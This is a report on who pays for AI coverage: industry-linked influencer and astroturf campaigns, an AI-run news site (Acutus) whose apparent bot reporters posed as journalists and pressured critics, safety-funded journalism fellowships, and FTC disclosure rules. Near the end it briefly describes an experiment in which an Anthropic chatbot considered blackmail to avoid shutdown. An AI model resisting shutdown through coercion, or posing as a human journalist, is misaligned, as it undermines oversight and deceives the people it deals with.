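OpenAI and other AI companies pay influencers to show people how to use their tools. Political groups with an interest in AI policy pay influencers to talk about China, regulation and the people who warn about AI. The best-documented examples come from Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, and from a series of campaigns that investigators have traced to the marketing firm Urban Legend.

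A creator who takes money to plan a holiday with ChatGPT on camera is advertising much as The Ringer's hosts did. Viewers can try the tool to see whether it works as well as the video suggested, but they have no such test for a claim that Chinese AI endangers Americans or that a bill in Congress would help China. They have to judge those claims partly by who is making them, so it matters more if they don't know who paid.

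Product videos can still affect how people think about risk. A video of a chatbot helping a child with homework makes the chatbot look safe for children without arguing that it is. But whoever pays for such a video wants customers. A paid post in favour of selling Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, to China is probably meant for voters and politicians, since hardly anyone who sees it could buy the chip.

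### Build American AI

People recruiting influencers for Build American AI offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. Lorenz reported in WIRED in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, and that the campaign had sample scripts about China. A staff member at SM4, the agency in charge, said the aim was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious threat to Americans' safety and well-being, according to a passage quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI.

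That is good pay for a short video but very little by the standards of political spending. Sledge found that Leading the Future and its rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, enough for about 10,000 such videos.

The campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies. An influencer who already worried about Chinese AI might have made the video without being paid. But if these influencers had rarely discussed the subject, the money probably changed what their followers heard.

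The Tech Oversight Project calls the ads undisclosed. WIRED reports more precisely that some posts were labeled as ads, but the label didn't name Build American AI. Viewers knew that someone had paid for these posts, but couldn't tell that it was a political group with a position on AI regulation. American rules on paid endorsements deal mainly with products, so they are poorly suited to this kind of post.

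#### Who funded it

Build American AI is a dark-money group, meaning it can spend on political messages without naming its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, has said that its money comes from Leading the Future, a super PAC that must name its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave the super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Together they gave as much as Marc Andreessen or Ben Horowitz.

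WIRED printed denials from OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. OpenAI has since repeated that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Leamer gave a different account in a text message on 3 May, writing that his project had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run the super PAC. Leading the Future told Transformer that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions.

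Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. That would reconcile the two accounts of the money, but it wouldn't explain why he thought corporate funders had a say. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane, to whom the talk show TBPN reports, also advised the super PAC when it was starting up, though OpenAI says he is no longer involved.

A senior OpenAI executive helped fund the organisation behind the China videos, and another advised on creating it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paid for the videos or approved the scripts. The agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, which is much stronger evidence of Leading the Future's involvement than of any donor's.

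Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote in a post quoted in Obsolete that congressional offices routinely describe what the super PAC Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. If so, OpenAI gets some of the benefit and some of the blame for the super PAC's campaigns, whether or not it has any control over them.

#### Buying supporters

Build American AI also paid to recruit supporters. By March 2026 it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that invited people to sign up, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The group then described the 500,000 or more people on its list, who had cost about a dollar each to recruit, as "grassroots" advocates. Someone who signs up through an ad may sincerely agree with it, so the list isn't necessarily fake, but a politician who heard the word "grassroots" might think these people had organised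 themselves.

### The Urban Legend campaigns

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified at least two dozen AI campaigns that appeared to run through Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. More than 80 X accounts took part over more than a year, and each campaign promoted a different web page, usually an article. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the influencers' reach at 14 million followers, though not every follower sees every post.

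Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a campaign group critical of AI companies. It therefore had more reason to look for payments from the industry's allies than from its opponents. But it published the data behind the investigation, so readers can check the pattern themselves.

#### What the links reveal

The links in these posts went from the link shortener Bitly to an address at mycreator.studio, and then almost instantly to the article. The mycreator.studio address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, so whoever ran it could count the readers each influencer had sent. Websites routinely count their own visitors this way, but here an intermediary did the counting. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI.

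Two clues connect the intermediary to Urban Legend. First, in 2022 WIRED identified a different web address, exc.to, that the firm used in its campaigns. An influencer who confirmed having a contract with Urban Legend had posted exc.to links, and those links also passed through mycreator.studio. Second, many of the links end at pages whose web addresses include the tag "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Model Republic found none that listed another source without also listing Urban Legend.

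The evidence of payment is less direct. A December 2023 copy of Urban Legend's web app includes terms under which influencers earn fees for "conversions" such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred tracked links, some about AI, publicly invited others to become paid influencers and linked to the firm's sign-up page. The influencers could therefore probably earn money from these posts. Some may have earned nothing because nobody clicked, and the terms may have changed since 2023.

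The links don't identify the client. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. For most of the other campaigns, Model Republic had to infer the possible client from who stood to gain. Several promoted material that served Nvidia's interests, including a letter from the company about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and an interview with Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026. Others promoted articles by an adviser at Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, the All-In host who advises President Trump on AI.

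| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The posts shared a tracking system | Their links pass through the same address | Shown |
| Urban Legend ran the system | Tags that name the firm, and its older links | Very likely |
| Influencers could earn money from the posts | The firm's 2023 terms and one influencer's invitation | Likely |
| Build American AI was a client | One post that disclosed it was an ad and named the group | Likely for that campaign |
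| Nvidia was a client | The campaigns served its interests | Not shown |

Nvidia gained from posts in favour of selling its chips to China. But Trump had approved the sales, so a group that wanted to support him could also have paid for the posts. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Someone probably paid for several of the articles too. Four of the five from the website Trending Politics were filed as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours, which suggests that someone had arranged the promotion in advance. A reader who saw an influencer recommend an article could therefore have mistaken the recommendation and the article for two independent opinions, when the same client may have bought both.

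#### Who the campaigns attacked

Many of the campaigns attacked AI companies. One of the most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic were "woke" and not loyal enough to the Trump administration. Urban Legend therefore probably carried messages both against OpenAI and for a group that OpenAI's president had helped fund through Leading the Future. A chipmaker, an AI developer and an ally of the president can all oppose new regulation and still disagree about who should profit from AI, so "the industry" is not a single client.

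Only three of the promoted articles, at most one in eight, took a cautionary stance on AI. This proportion counts each article once, so if influencers shared those three unusually often, cautionary articles would have made up more of what their followers saw.

Many of these influencers might have supported Trump's chip policy without being paid. Payment could still have changed how often they posted about it and which articles they linked to. Paying per click may also have affected the tone, because it gives influencers a reason to make posts alarming to attract more clicks. A flat fee, like the $5,000 that Build American AI's agencies offered, gives influencers more reason to satisfy the agency.

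#### A weaker case

Similar wording is weaker evidence of payment than tracked links. In January 2026 about a dozen conservative influencers suddenly attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to America's adversaries. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that two posts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two had the same rare typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several called the bill a Democratic scheme, although a Republican had introduced it and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

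The repeated error is good evidence that the two influencers copied from a common text. It doesn't show that anyone paid them, since political allies often share talking points without being paid. Model Republic said that there might have been no paid campaign. It also reported that several of the accounts had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by another marketing firm, Influenceable, but did not establish whether that firm was involved.

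Some of Nvidia's online defenders were fake accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced thousands of posts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Counting every post in favour of chip sales as the work of paid influencers would therefore give a badly wrong number.

### Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, to ask for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had published 94 articles since the end of December. He offered only a written interview, and his email already contained the article's full title.

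Tyler Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. Johnston runs The Midas Project, and an anonymous X account that he links to the same political network had already targeted him, so he wasn't a neutral investigator. But much of his evidence came from Acutus's code, which anyone could read in a web browser. The code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. An AI detector also rated 69% of the articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly so.

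Human editors at Acutus seem to have done very little. According to the site's records, it typically published an article ten seconds after someone resolved the last problem flagged by its AI reviewer. It published 42 articles even though the reviewer's overall verdict was that they still needed revision.

About 15% of the articles covered AI. These articles criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. The campaign group PauseAI says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it also heard from Chen, who was writing about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

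One Acutus article targeted the income of a critic, John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI and runs a video production firm. It named the firm's clients and said Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him after his remarks on the podcast about people burning down data centres. A podcaster with no sponsors can be vulnerable to this pressure if he has another business.

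#### Who was behind it

Johnston traced Acutus to Leading the Future through a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. Only four posts on X had linked to the Acutus site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes, and its articles often suited the interests of Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

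A client list doesn't show who paid for a particular article, so Futurism was fair to call the connection to OpenAI "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future's reply is better evidence. In a post quoted in Obsolete, the group said an outside vendor had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

That reply confirms that a contractor for the super PAC used the site. It doesn't establish whether the contractor did so on the super PAC's behalf, or whether Novus ran the site, as Johnston believes. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paid for Acutus or knew about it. PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI, which goes well beyond the evidence. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeated Johnston's findings without adding any, so it doesn't independently confirm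 them.

Acutus had almost no readers. It published nothing new after Johnston exposed it, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Its articles could still have been useful to someone who wanted to send a link to a politician or to a critic's clients. The site also allowed AI companies' web crawlers to read it, so its operators may have hoped that chatbots would repeat its claims.

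Financial records may not show who pays for projects like this. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs financed largely by Leading the Future. It alleges that they passed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If that is right, outsiders couldn't tell from the records which vendors finally received the money.

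### Which dangers the campaigns raised

The campaigns often presented AI as dangerous, but the danger usually came from China or from political opponents.

| Campaign | Danger it stressed | Remedy it favoured or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's videos | China's progress in AI | Keeping America ahead |
| Urban Legend posts on Nvidia | Losing American dominance in AI | Selling chips to China |
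| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act | Losing the AI race to China | Leaving chip exports to the president |
| Urban Legend posts on "woke" AI | Political bias at OpenAI and Anthropic | Closer alignment with the Trump administration |
| Acutus articles on AI | Extreme rhetoric from AI's critics | Less regulation and less trust in the critics |

Groups with very different aims have used fear of China to support their positions. When Leading the Future began, it promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025), and used this as an argument against burdensome regulation in the United States. In the posts about Nvidia, influencers cited competition with China as a reason to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, while Anthropic cites it as a reason to restrict those sales. All three could agree that Chinese AI is a threat, so a study that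 counted only how often influencers mentioned the threat would miss the disagreement over policy.

The campaigns mostly mocked the idea that AI could escape human control. Some articles promoted through Urban Legend attacked "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear catastrophe. Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second pretended to be a frightened critic of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. According to Transformer, Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was responsible for several such accounts.

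An account like "John Doomer" can discredit a concern without arguing against it. Someone who saw the rifle might decide that people who worry about AI are violent, and Acutus was blaming activists for violence at about the same time. Build American AI made its admission days after OpenAI publicly said that groups campaigning on AI shouldn't use deceptive tactics such as astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

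The main themes Model Republic describes don't include copyright, harm to children or data centres' energy use, though the three cautionary articles may have covered some of these topics. Leaving them out of the main themes fits AI developers' interests, but paid political posts usually push one or two points and ignore everything else. These cases can't show what paid posts about AI are like as a whole, because investigators have looked mainly for campaigns that help the industry, and groups that worry about AI pay influencers too.

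Build American AI's position on regulation has softened. In May 2026 it endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill that OpenAI already supported, though it objected to a requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models. Leading the Future later endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions against Alex Bores, who co-wrote it. Transformer pointed out that these changes followed OpenAI's own. The changes would also make sense for any political group responding to AI's growing unpopularity with voters.

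The super PACs sometimes ran election ads with messages unrelated to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter could agree with either message without learning what the ad's funders wanted from Congress on AI.

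## Do groups that warn about AI risk also pay for coverage?

Groups that warn about AI risk also pay for coverage. They fund reporters at established newsrooms, give grants to podcasts, train video creators and sponsor episodes on popular YouTube channels. They spend far less on the media than AI companies do, but a larger share of their money goes directly to content about AI and its dangers.

### The Tarbell Center

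The best-documented payer is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. It has received about $26.0 million, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of publicly recorded grants. Of this, 89% came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave another 8%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns about AI's dangers, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

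Tarbell therefore depends far more on Coefficient than Kiplinger's did on all mutual fund companies combined, which supplied 28% of its advertising revenue. In September 2026 the Tarbell Center returned $28,650 in donations collected by the site Manifund because it objected to someone Manifund had hired, but it could hardly afford to return Coefficient's $23.1 million.

Tarbell's best-known programme is a one-year fellowship. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of full-time training in AI and journalism, then nine months as a reporter in a newsroom. Most fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, which the newsroom does not pay. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell's fellows report on AI, unlike the Lenfest fellows whom OpenAI helps to fund.

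### The NBC News story

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, which mentioned FLI.

According to Semafor, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid a story's author, not about the reporting. NBC News then quietly added a note to the story disclosing the connection.

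OpenAI had found a real conflict of interest. FLI had helped to fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter, and readers of a story about OpenAI's treatment of its critics would have wanted to know that. But FLI provided only 0.6% of Tarbell's funding, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates FLI's support to 2024, the year before the story. There is no public evidence that FLI influenced the story. If the source of a reporter's salary matters, Coefficient Giving's 89% share is a bigger concern, and it applies to everything Tarbell's fellows write about AI.

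Crosson told Semafor that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the story instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions". Bajekal used to be the executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC News, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors, but wouldn't say so on the record. An executive at another of Tarbell's partners said this was "just OpenAI looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

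Max Tani, who wrote the Semafor article, thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including some that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Tani still advised editors to think twice about taking in journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani asked a leading expert on the ethics of nonprofit media to comment, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

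### Paying for a subject

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But the review gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same subject. Its examples include chatbots that could encourage self-harm, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. Critics usually say that talk of extinction distracts from these harms, so the review is poor evidence that the fellowship spreads fear of extinction.

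The fellowship probably increases total AI coverage. The Examiner noted that NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff might not have hired another AI reporter with its own money. The programme also grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

The Tarbell Center's appeals to donors and applicants are better evidence of what it hopes to change. In 2025 it told donors that newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists doubted that AI could soon transform or endanger society. It wanted reporting on AI to be at least as urgent as reporting on climate change, and aimed to support 10,000 stories by 2030. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists, told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". A pitch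 to worried donors naturally stresses their worries, so these statements may exaggerate Tarbell's influence, but they leave little doubt that it wants to affect which subjects newsrooms cover.

A firewall can stop a funder from editing an article, but not from choosing to pay for a reporter on AI rather than, say, housing. Tarbell also designs the three-month course that fellows take before they join a newsroom. A course can affect which experts reporters trust and which dangers seem serious to them, even if nobody at Tarbell sees their drafts.

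Sometimes a donor is also a source. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, partly because its journalists had interviewed him and asked well-prepared, critical questions. His praise is evidence of their skill, but he isn't a neutral judge. Tarbell later returned the money, along with the other donations it had received through Manifund.

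Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the outlet that revealed Nathan Leamer's text messages about who funded Build American AI. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and states the outlet's belief that AI could pose risks to society as a whole. Transformer takes no advertising. It promises to disclose the connection whenever it reports on a funder, but it doesn't disclose reporters' friendships. None of this makes Leamer's messages less genuine, but some of the most detailed reporting on the industry's political money comes from an outlet funded by people who worry about the industry.

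The same foundation also funds journalism that isn't specifically about AI. In 2025 it gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for work on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Examiner pointed out that The Argument has since called for a right to sue AI companies and favourably reviewed a book on extinction. Because the grant's stated purpose wasn't AI coverage, this is weak evidence that the money influenced such coverage. But OpenAI's licensing deals don't pay for opinions about AI either, and in both cases the publisher can guess the funder's views.

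### Grants to NPR

In September 2025, Tarbell planned to spend $500,000 testing grants to whole newsrooms. A year later, it pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR will get another $250,000 for its "Power and Influence" desk to cover AI's connections with politics and money.

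A $480,000 grant would have equalled nearly a tenth of TBPN's 2025 advertising revenue. A new podcast probably earns less, so it would depend more on the grant, although NPR's support may reduce that dependence.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through the newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell hadn't interfered with editorial decisions. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the journalists who assessed applications for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, which were a separate programme. There is no evidence that Newton had any say in awarding the NPR money.

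One of the new fund's priorities is how AI companies and allied political groups influence American politics. A good test of its independence would be whether its grantees examine Public First, a network that receives money from Anthropic, as closely as they examine Leading the Future. They could also investigate Coefficient Giving.

### Paying creators

The Frame Fellowship brought 11 video makers and other online creators to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026. They had to devote 60% of their content during the program to AI's effects on society, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Content about job losses counted as well as content about catastrophe, so the rule didn't require a particular opinion. Still, it covered most of what a creator published for two months, whereas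 a podcast ad takes up a few minutes and leaves the rest of the episode to the host.

*The Frame Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, advertised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources, but did not give amounts. Manifund ran the programme with two other groups, Mox and Explainable. Mox had earlier proposed a similar fellowship, calling it "attention arbitrage", and estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing. That estimate does not measure whether viewers learned anything true.

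*The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators in AI Safety* (Singh, 2026), written by one of Frame's founders, reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with over 7 million estimated views, or about 27,000 views each. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as FLI and ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. This later support may affect their work more than the eight-week rule did. A creator who hopes for another contract has a reason to keep making videos about AI risk, and perhaps to avoid concluding that the risk is small.

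The second group of 14 creators began a ten-week programme in September 2026. Singh had offered AI safety organisations a track in which fellows would join them and "amplify your messages". *Meet the Fellows* lists at least six of the 14 as assigned to particular organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. One of these fellows, an investigative journalist who has worked for The New York Times, was to make videos with The Midas Project, which investigated Acutus and the Urban Legend campaigns. These fellows produce content for an organisation with a position on AI, much as TBPN's hosts help with OpenAI's communications, and viewers need to know about that relationship just as much.

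#### Sponsored videos

ControlAI also pays established YouTubers. The Washington Post reported that ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science series, reached 1.8 million. The newspaper didn't report what ControlAI paid for either video.

Green doesn't seem to share his sponsor's main fear. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but that he takes a range of views seriously and has interviewed critics of AI companies without sponsorship. The money apparently didn't change his opinion, but it may have affected what his viewers heard if SciShow would otherwise have made that episode about something else.

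The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme launched in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the programme's application form. Some videos that these groups support are about how quickly AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave, rather than extinction.

Online audiences can push creators towards alarming content even when a sponsor doesn't. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

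### Weiss-Blatt's critique

Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink that a few rich donors have given fear of extinction far more prominence than it would otherwise have. She holds Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Many of the donors and organisations belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members reason that even a small chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of money and attention. Reporters quote the organisations' warnings without mentioning the donors or the movement, so readers could easily mistake a network with shared funders for many independent experts.

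Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that these donors funded the organisations, but much less that their money increased coverage. The same article offers another explanation, that frightening stories attract readers. Roose's 2023 account of a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot was one of the most-read stories in New York Times history, according to Microsoft's chief technology officer. Such high readership would give editors a reason to run more of these stories without any donor's help. Tarbell was only about a year old when extinction filled the headlines in 2023, so its fellowships can explain very little of that coverage. When Allaham and colleagues counted AI harms in news from 27 countries, existential risks were among the least covered.

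The donors' money may have mattered more before reporters became interested. It paid for research groups and campaigns when few other funders would, so in 2023 reporters who wanted to write about the risk of extinction from AI had people to quote. A researcher who looked only at grants to newsrooms would miss that effect.

Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to say who is giving these warnings, what ideas influenced those people and who funds their work. She doesn't ask reporters to reject the warnings. Those questions are just as useful when an AI executive says the risks are under control.

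### Funders with nothing to sell

Defenders of this funding can reply that a foundation has no product to protect. OpenAI loses customers if people decide that ChatGPT is dangerous, but Coefficient Giving doesn't earn more when people fear AI. This difference matters because a company has particular failures it would like to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told The Washington Post that AI safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies.

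But a funder with strong beliefs also has stories it would rather not see published, such as an investigation showing that a warning was exaggerated or that its grants achieved nothing. According to Semafor, critical coverage in Politico bothered Open Philanthropy, and the foundation hired more communications staff and changed its name. An ideological funder may also be more persistent than a company, because a company has reason to stop buying ads that don't sell anything, while a donor who fears extinction may keep paying for years without any return.

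The claim that these funders have no commercial interest is also doubtful. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together account for about 97% of Tarbell's recorded funding. If the two men still have a financial stake in Anthropic, they could gain from stories that damage OpenAI, such as the NBC News story. However, Tarbell's fellows have also criticised Anthropic, and a donor who wanted only to help Anthropic would have cheaper ways to do it.

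Kokotajlo worries about a different effect, that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt them badly. That bias would be hard to notice, because a reporter could describe the danger vividly while saying little about halting development. Researchers could look for both problems by comparing Tarbell fellows with other AI reporters in the same newsrooms. They could measure how often each group criticises OpenAI and Anthropic, and how often it discusses remedies that would be expensive for Anthropic.

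Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks money from both camps has polarised the field and that AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Even when funders disagree about extinction risk, their combined spending can draw attention away from other subjects.

### How the two sides compare

A few days before Tarbell's commitment to journalism, OpenAI promised another $10 million to Lenfest's fellowships, half in cash and half in credits for its products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

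| | Groups that warn about AI risk | AI companies and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to newsrooms | $10 million from Tarbell by the end of 2027, for reporting on AI | $10 million more from OpenAI for Lenfest, half in credits, mainly for using AI |
| Podcasts and talk shows | $480,000 for *Machine Gods* | A reported $100 million or more for TBPN, and about $3.0 million in ChatGPT podcast ads in one month |
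| Creators | $100,000 a month planned by FLI; ControlAI's prices unknown | $5,000 offered for one TikTok video; total unknown |
| Control over content | None claimed over fellows' stories; a 60% rule on subject at Frame | None claimed over licensed publishers or TBPN; sample scripts from Build American AI's campaign |
| Disclosure | Tarbell names larger donors, but NBC News added its note only after a complaint | Axios omits its OpenAI deal from most stories; some influencer ads didn't name the sponsor |

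AI companies spend more on the media overall. Google's estimated spending on television ads for AI products in less than four months of 2026 was about three times what Tarbell has received since 2022. But groups that warn about AI risk seem to give much more in grants for reporting on AI, since OpenAI's grants mostly help newsrooms use the technology. Tarbell is more open about its donors than Build American AI.

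The figures on payments to creators are too incomplete to show which side spends more. FLI's $100,000 a month is what it plans to spend, and neither Frame nor Build American AI has published a full account of what it pays creators. View counts can't replace these figures, because a popular channel might charge a cause it likes much less than it charges a company.

Anthropic is hard to classify. It sells AI, but its $40 million for Public First Action supports a campaign for safeguards. That amount is more than Tarbell has received from all its donors.

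## What must be disclosed, and does disclosure work?

American law generally requires podcasters, publishers and influencers to disclose payments for promoting a product, but often not payments for arguing about AI policy. No general rule requires an outlet to tell its audience that an AI company licenses its articles. Disclosure also works less well than hoped. Many people miss the label, and in one well-known experiment, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice.

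### Paid praise for a product

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, covers paid recommendations in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The guides aren't laws, but they show how the agency applies its general ban on deceptive practices. An endorsement is a promotional message that the audience will probably take as the speaker's own opinion. The endorser must disclose any material connection to the seller, meaning a tie that could affect how much people trust the endorsement and that they wouldn't reasonably expect. This applies even if only a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't expect the tie.

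A material connection can be a friendship, a free product or the possibility of being paid. In one of the FTC's examples, a tennis player with a contract to promote an eye clinic praises it on social media. The player should disclose the contract even if the clinic didn't pay for that post. By the same reasoning, a host who reads Claude ads every month should mention the ads when praising Claude during an interview, unless most listeners already know about them.

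The disclosure has to be difficult to miss. Someone who makes a claim aloud should also disclose the connection aloud, so a list of sponsors in the show notes isn't enough on its own. But the endorser doesn't have to say how much the sponsor paid, so a listener can't tell whether a sponsor bought one cheap slot or provides half of the show's income. Studies of magazines suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

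Some practices are deceptive even with a disclosure. The FTC describes a website that sells manufacturers higher places in its headphone rankings. Disclosing the payments wouldn't be adequate, because the payments determine the rankings. An AI newsletter that sold places in a ranking of chatbots would have the same problem.

These rules apply to what endorsers say, not to what they leave out. If the tennis player wears another sponsor's clothes on a talk show but never mentions them, the player doesn't have to disclose the sponsorship, because the player has made no claim about the clothes. A host who never brings up a sponsor's safety failures has made no claim either. Researchers found that media outlets ran fewer stories about car recalls when the manufacturer was an advertiser, and the same could happen at an AI podcast without breaking any disclosure rule.

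### Sponsored articles that sell nothing

In guidance on sponsored content, FTC staff give the example of a running shoe company that pays a fitness magazine for an article on the 20 most beautiful places to vacation. The article carries the company's logo but doesn't promote its shoes, so the magazine doesn't have to identify it as an advertisement. An article on running mistakes that recommended the shoes would need a clear label on the magazine's main page and on the article.

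Suppose an AI developer paid a newsletter for an article about AI speeding up cancer research that named none of the developer's products. Going by the vacation example, the newsletter wouldn't need to label the article as an ad. But the FTC's definition of "product" in its endorsement guides includes a company or a whole industry, so paid praise for AI in general might count as an endorsement. It is unclear which interpretation would prevail. An article opposing a state AI law would have even less connection to anything being sold.

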